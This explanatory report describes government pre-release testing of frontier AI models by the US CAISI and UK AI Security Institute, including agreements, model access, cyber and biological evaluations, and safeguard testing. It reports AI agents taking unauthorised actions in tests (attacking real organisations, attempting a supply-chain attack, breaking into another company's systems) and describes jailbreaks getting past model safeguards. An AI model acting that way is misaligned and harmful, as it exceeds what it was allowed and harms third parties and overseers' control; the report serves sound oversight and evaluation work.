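# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and whether voluntary schemes become mandatory in practice

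## What is pre-release government testing, and how did it begin?

In pre-release government testing, the developer of an advanced AI model lets government specialists examine the model before the public can use it. The specialists look mainly for abilities that would help someone break into computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST, does this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Both bodies work by agreement with developers. Official documents usually call the practice "pre-deployment evaluation".

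### Frontier models and their release

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same skill can often be used for good or harm. For example, a model that can help a program's owner find and fix a flaw can also help a thief find it.

"Release" means different things for different models. Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers that it or its partners control, and customers send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can filter those requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can download them, run the model privately and retrain it to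 stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Limited release falls between the two, with the developer giving access only to chosen organisations.

The argument that a release is hard to undo is strongest for open-weight models. It also applies to closed models to some extent, because shutting down a service does not remove an attack tool that a user has already built with it.

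Governments also want to see models before release because some capabilities bear directly on national security. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. The order covered models even if their developers had added safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters to block dangerous help, presumably because safeguards can fail.

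Governments also know things that developers do not. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard, and much of that information is classified. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. It also noted that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

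### The first institutes and agreements

Pre-release government testing grew out of voluntary promises by AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They also promised to share information on risks with governments, but they did not promise to give governments unreleased models. The promises did not cover products already on sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, noted that an accompanying document limited the promises to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier".

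Biden's order followed on October 30 and, unlike the commitments, was compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing potentially dangerous models had to give the government their training plans, their measures for protecting the weights, and the results of their own red-teaming, which is testing by people who try to make a system misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

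Days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments and leading developers agreed that states should also take part in testing. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said of the companies that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). He launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, and it was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. In February 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers and could not evaluate every model that came out, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power spent on training and how widely the developer would make the model available (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By then it had begun testing models before their release, according to an institute progress report.

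The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute within NIST at about the same time. The institute first gained formal access to models on August 29, 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. These agreements added voluntary testing to the American system, while the existing reporting duty remained compulsory.

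That duty ended on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (Reuters, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025). The institute survived the revocation. The Conference Board, a business research group, explained at the time that the institute had a legal foundation separate from the order, though its future was unclear.

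In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a narrower job. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI was also to assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and to resist what the department considered burdensome regulation by other governments. The new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Although the administration had set out to dismantle its predecessor's AI policy, the statement kept the part that later mattered most, voluntary agreements with developers, as one of CAISI's tasks.

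### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair their own software before attackers obtained similar tools. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

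A company's account of its own product deserves some caution, and here a government tester could provide a second measurement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

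The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected systems once it had access to the network, but that its ability against well-defended ones remained unknown. Some of the public alarm went further than this finding, which is still serious because many real organisations are weakly protected.

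In a later round of tests by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the network attack in three of ten attempts, while a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six. One company's decision to hold back a model could give defenders some time, but other companies would soon reach the same level. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering later models with advanced cyber abilities to vetted security professionals, in three tiers of access.

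The White House's cyber office quickly called in technology companies and trade groups, and officials began to discuss an executive order on testing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House "preparing to become a gatekeeper" fifteen months after Trump had promised to free AI from government constraints. Mythos Preview probably sped up this change more than it caused it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cited one person familiar with the discussions, who said a security framework for government use of AI was in preparation before the model appeared, and CAISI was already evaluating models.

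On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of leading American developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, but Desmarais noted in the Euronews article *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* that it did not explain what had changed. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of unreleased models.

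CAISI, the organisation at the centre of these agreements, was small and unsettled. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, according to a think tank cited in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Its new director, Chris Fall, had replaced a man whom officials reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, as first reported in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

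### Testing, approval and licensing

In pre-release testing, an outside body measures what a model can do and reports the results to the developer, and perhaps to other parts of government, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. The British institute has said from the start that it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as "safe", and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Part of the reason is scientific. The institute conceded in its founding paper that evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do, so it cannot honestly certify that a model is safe.

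Under an approval system, a product stays off the market until a government agency approves it, as with new medicines and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business in May 2026 that AI systems should be released once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". More than 60 allies of the president, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked for mandatory testing and government approval in a letter published with Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But even officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval, and some wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them.

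A licence is permission for a company or an activity, usually with conditions, and the state can refuse or revoke it. A licensed developer might not need consent for each model, but it could not operate without its licence. Licensing and approval overlap in practice, and American officials tend to disclaim them together. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026 to set up voluntary early access for the government, disavows any licensing, preclearance (approval) or permitting requirement.

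Whether a scheme is compulsory is a separate question from whether the government runs tests or can block a release. Biden's order required companies to report, but it did not provide for independent government tests or give the government a veto. A legislature could make government testing compulsory and still leave the release decision with the company. Experienced reporters have confused these distinctions. Axios, for example, had to correct a story that said Biden's order provided for independent government tests.

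Supporters of the present arrangement see it as a light-touch way for the government to learn of dangers early. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thinks the country's spy agencies should see powerful models early and called the alternative "insane", as quoted in Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the June order by saying it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But Görgen reports that in May, when a draft with a similar disclaimer was circulating, Sacks told a senior official that he still feared the voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory.

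Critics think the voluntary scheme is already close to mandatory in practice. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) called the scheme "a licensing system in disguise". He argues that the government can use other powers, such as export controls, to punish a developer that does not cooperate, and that it uses these powers without a published standard or a route of appeal. He would rather have Congress write limits into law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treated it as an open question whether officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates". Both sides accept that no American law obliges a developer to submit its model to CAISI, but they disagree about what would happen to a leading developer that refused.

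## What happens when a developer hands over an unreleased model?

Developers follow much the same steps with CAISI in Washington and UK AISI in London. They sign a general agreement, give the evaluators a version of the unreleased model, and hear privately what the tests found. They then decide what to fix and when to launch. Neither institute can delay or stop a release. But other parts of government do have powers over developers, and in June 2026 CAISI's parent department used one on a model released three days earlier.

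### The agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding in 2024. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do together and usually creates no duty that a court would enforce. NIST said at the time that the American institute would work closely with its British counterpart on its feedback to the two companies. According to NIST, the agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified environments, and the parties kept them flexible so that they could respond quickly as models improve. Loose wording suits a technology that changes every few months, but it gives both sides little to rely on in a dispute.

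NIST described the agreements in these two announcements but did not include their text. The announcements do not specify a notice period before a launch, a minimum number of days for testing, who pays for the computing time, or what happens if the evaluators and the developer disagree about a finding. Executive Order 14409 has since added a 30-day window for models with advanced cyber abilities, but under a separate scheme.

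British testing is voluntary too. The AI Security Institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On May 5, 2026, the institute and CAISI each announced an agreement with Microsoft. The British agreement covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended the voluntary system that August but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

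The two institutes have also had an agreement with each other since April 2024. It provides for joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models. A developer that deals with one institute may therefore end up dealing with both, presumably with its consent.

Handing over an unreleased model requires developers to trust evaluators with trade secrets. The AI Security Institute describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged". Several of its leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with this background are probably much better at finding a model's weaknesses, but a company might reasonably hesitate to show an unreleased product to a rival's former employees,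 some of whom may return to industry. American freedom-of-information law gives developers some protection by exempting trade secrets from disclosure.

### The version of the model

Evaluators want a model early enough for their findings to be useful but late enough for it to resemble the finished product. These aims conflict because developers keep changing a model until it launches. In 2025 the British institute tested what it called a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a copy of the model as it stood at one point in its development.

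Test results from an unreleased model can go out of date quickly. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened protections against misuse, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This work included training the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and adding monitoring that can halt unauthorised activity. Safeguard tests done before these changes would have described a version that customers never saw. Findings about the model's abilities would have stayed accurate for longer, because safeguards restrict the use of an ability without removing it.

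Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST acknowledged in May 2026. Evaluators can learn little about what a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Testing without safeguards lets them measure what help the model could give someone who stole the weights or got past the protections. Evaluators also need to test the complete product, safeguards included, because most people will use that version, including most people with bad intentions.

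Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with the same published specifications but different safeguards (InfoQ, 2026). A measurement of one's raw ability should therefore hold for the other, but a test of Fable 5's safeguards would provide almost no information about Mythos 5.

Even a model tested "with safeguards" may not have all of them switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attempts, in some of the company's own tests, to talk the model out of its refusals while classifiers were switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI noted that these tests therefore measured only one layer of its defences. A government evaluator has to know which layers came with the model, or the results are hard to interpret.

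### Access to the model

In the simplest form of access, the evaluator uses the model through an interface, as paying customers use a closed model. This is enough for most tests of ability, and the evaluator can connect the model to hacking tools or a simulated network. But without the weights, the evaluator cannot retrain the model or study its internal workings directly unless the developer provides extra tools.

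Starting in May 2025, OpenAI let the British institute attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before either product was on sale. The institute worked on a weekly cycle and used tools that OpenAI does not offer the public. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's own account of this testing.

An interface is less suitable for secret work. A developer running the model could read the officials' questions, and a question about a particular problem in weapons design may reveal what the government knows. Testing in a classified environment keeps the questions and answers on a secure system, but the developer must install the model there or let the government do so. Either arrangement raises the risk that outsiders will gain access to the weights, a company's most valuable property. NIST did not explain in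 May how CAISI and the developers divide that risk.

Evaluators have the most freedom when they have the model's weights. They can then retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it for as long as their own computers allow.

Developers also depend on the evaluator to keep the model contained. The British institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). The institute has since changed the security of its test environment and says that work remains. This incident suggests that a model might do damage while in the government's hands, a different risk from the usual worry that officials might leak a company's secrets.

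### The evaluators and their tests

CAISI is the main point of contact for companies, but evaluators from across the US government may also take part in testing. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. When NIST formed the taskforce in November 2024, its members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. This lets a developer sign one agreement with a civilian agency and have its model examined by people who know about weapons and intelligence.

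The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal for the Energy Department, holds the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear risks. In October 2024, President Biden directed it to build up the ability to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. NIST did not mention the agency when it announced the May 2026 agreements.

The British institute has more of this expertise in-house. Its roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it works with the national security agencies on emerging threats. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

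The tests start with batches of questions that a computer can mark, then move on to long practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. Specialists also try to defeat the model's safeguards by hand. In some cases they also attack the software around the model, looking for ordinary security holes.

### Findings and fixes

Evaluators report their findings to the developer privately. The best-known American example involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on a computer. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it and built a demonstration attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's summary. Exchanges like this are useful to everyone involved and companies are happy to publicise them, but a developer that ignored a finding would have little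 reason to disclose it.

Evaluators cannot require a developer to fix the problems they find. The Star reported in May 2026 that the British institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini, and the companies sell those models to the public. Developers may have closed some of the gaps in response first, but a serious finding from a government tester does not necessarily prevent a release.

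Evaluators can also inform the rest of the government. NIST lists helping the government clearly understand AI capabilities among the purposes of the agreements, along with voluntary product improvements. A developer therefore shares its model with people who advise ministers and security agencies, and has no obvious control over their conclusions.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on June 9. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few of its Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

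Before launching the model, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's protections across many kinds of request. According to InfoQ, the company said that more than 1,000 hours of effort had produced none, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in early testing. Anthropic therefore launched the model after a government evaluator had found signs of weakness. It may well have strengthened the safeguards in between, but either way the company itself decided whether and when to launch.

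On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others, and it updated the safeguards.

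CAISI's testing is most visible at this point, after the launch. Anthropic said the centre's researchers had "tested both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were extremely strong, as quoted in the Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls after about two weeks. The episode changed the safeguards on a model already on the market. The export controls and a private company's research created the pressure for that change, and CAISI checked the old and new safeguards. Its favourable verdict reached the public in Anthropic's words, which are weaker evidence than a published report.

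GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is a useful comparison because OpenAI did delay it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains that it paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running a hacking test broke into another company's systems. It restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. OpenAI presents these as its own decisions under its own safety policy. It mentions external testing of the safeguards but does not name a government tester.

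The AI Security Institute published results on OpenAI's Astra on September 28, when customers had already been using the model for 25 days. In simulations, Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute reports to developers privately, so OpenAI may have seen the findings sooner, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the model before September 28 had to do so without them.

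### Staff, money and computing time

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute gives its funding as £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff, while CAISI had about 30 people in all in the spring of 2026. The United States therefore has a much smaller testing body than Britain, although most of the leading developers are American.

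The gap in output looks narrower, but the published counts measure different things. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. One model can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can last an afternoon or some months. CAISI's total also includes models that were already public. Neither figure is the number of models tested before release, which would matter most here.

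Computing time is a growing part of the cost of testing. The British institute found in 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing than usual, so a test that allows too little can understate what a model can do. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which helps when it has the model's weights or runs its own simulations. When it tests a closed model through an interface, most of the computing happens on the developer's machines, regardless of who pays for it.

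Developers contribute staff time as well. Their employees have to prepare a special version of the model, answer the evaluators' questions and fix the problems they find, often in the busy weeks before a launch. OpenAI evidently thinks this is worthwhile, since it has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Besides its difficulties with money, CAISI has lost its director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since. By November the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to findings being softened to suit the industry. Others think that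 being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding.

### What reaches the public

The two institutes began by publishing joint reports on their pre-release tests, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. Their publishing practices have since diverged.

The British institute still publishes a good deal, though it does not disclose everything. In 2026 it issued results on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and it gives away much of its testing software so that others can use and check its methods. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being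 tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In the United States, reports have largely stopped. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why CAISI had removed details of its agreements with companies and why officials had blocked its assessments.

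There was at least one exception. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found it weaker at hacking than the leading American closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Khanna complained that CAISI's recent work on Chinese models left out their political censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan. Still, an American agency can more easily publish on a foreign rival's model than on an unreleased product from a company that can withdraw its cooperation.

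The newer scheme's rules are also hard to see. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government that September. Despite the agreement, the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

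## What do the tests measure, and what can they show?

Evaluators measure what a model can do and, separately, how well its safeguards stop people from using those abilities for harm. Hacking is the easiest ability to test realistically, because a computer can host both the attacker and the target. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, evaluators have to rely on indirect tests because they can't let a model help make a real weapon.

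### Cyber abilities

In the basic cyber test, the capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a security flaw in a program or small system to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". A computer checks the string, so marking is quick and objective. UK AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A score of 70% on such a suite means that the model solved 70% of the tasks within the computing budget. It doesn't show what share of companies the model could break into.

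Evaluators can also turn results into a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that this horizon, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and the test suite started to become too easy for them. Once models solve nearly every task, evaluators need harder ones to tell which model is stronger.

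CAISI has published detailed results on Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which CAISI ran on its own servers, with closed American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. The table gives scores in per cent.

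| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public programming test and by 36 on the private one. The tests differ in content and difficulty, but the gap may be wider on the private test partly because answers to public tests end up in models' training data. A developer's strong results on public tests are therefore weak evidence of a model's ability, which is a good reason for government evaluators to keep some tests private.

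To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A single score doesn't show some differences between skills, such as Mythos Preview being far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks but no better at capture-the-flag.

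The AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate with its own tests, putting GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can combine many steps into a complete attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from the 32-step corporate network on which UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the strongest models did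 on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes published these findings on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model but before its planned deadline for releasing the weights.

That network's designers deliberately left a route for the attacker. In December, UK AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, whose designers reviewed its security and left no such route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

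Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that this network, like the earlier one, had no security team watching it. The result is still strong evidence that a model can find its own way through a carefully designed network that nobody is defending. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by two British government bodies, DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned more generally that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real conditions. The NCSC still told organisations after the Zero Energy result to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

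### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

In biology, evaluators test models on parts of the work needed to make a weapon. They start with question sets on subjects such as laboratory methods and compare the models' answers with those of human experts. UK AISI (2024) tested five publicly available models in this way for expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models were rapidly overtaking the institute's expert baselines.

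A high score shows that a model has knowledge an attacker would otherwise need from an expert. It doesn't show whether a novice could use that knowledge, since laboratory work also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. General science exams are even less informative. They are of little use for ranking models by danger, because very different models can get nearly the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%.

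In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge whether its advice would work. A good specialist will notice when a plausible answer contains a fatal mistake, which an automatic marker might miss. But the result depends on the specialist, so evaluators have trouble comparing models tested by different people. UK AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

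The most direct evidence comes from a human uplift study, in which researchers randomly split novices into two groups to attempt a harmless stand-in task. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Because the split is random, a large enough difference is probably due to the model.

These studies are slow and need many people. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 20% with the model. By the standard formula, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, which is hard to arrange in the weeks before a launch. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found methodological problems at every stage. Among the remedies they describe are shared libraries of tasks and fixed versions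 of the testing software. The American government is still working out its own method: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of guidance in November, with comments open until February 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.)

Evaluators can use the same methods for chemical weapons. The practical obstacles differ, because an attacker has to obtain controlled ingredients, then produce and handle a toxic substance without being poisoned. Few results on chemical weapons are public. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a set of sensitive biology questions but no equivalent for chemistry.

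Tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are the most secret because they depend on classified knowledge. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such tests. A high nuclear score would also be weaker evidence than a high biology score that a model could help someone build a usable weapon, since even a well-informed group would still need enriched uranium or plutonium.

### Safeguards

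Evaluators test safeguards by switching them on and trying to get harmful help. CAISI's cyber test set has 30 openly malicious requests. CAISI makes each request plainly, then tries again with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It records both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, because a model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working attacks without any stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards evidently responded more to how a request was worded than to what the work could be used for. Defenders need to do similar work, so refusing all of it would hinder them. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not grade those answers for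 accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count against the model as much as a detailed correct one.

Companies also test each other's models. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple methods got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so an independent repeat would be useful.

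For open-weight models, all these figures are a lower limit on the danger, since users can retrain the refusals away.

### How much can a clean result prove?

Suppose evaluators send a model *n* harmful requests and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

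(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A model that refused all 30 requests in a set like CAISI's could fail on up to about 10% of similar requests. To lower the bound to 0.1%, evaluators would need 3,000 refusals in a row. At that rate, a service that received a million harmful requests would answer a thousand of them.

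Small samples also limit what the cyber results can show. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Results from a single network are also weak evidence of how a model would perform on other networks, however many times the test is repeated.

The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will face and that the trials are independent. An adversary breaks both assumptions. NIST makes a distinction related to the first assumption, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, as Executive Gov explains.

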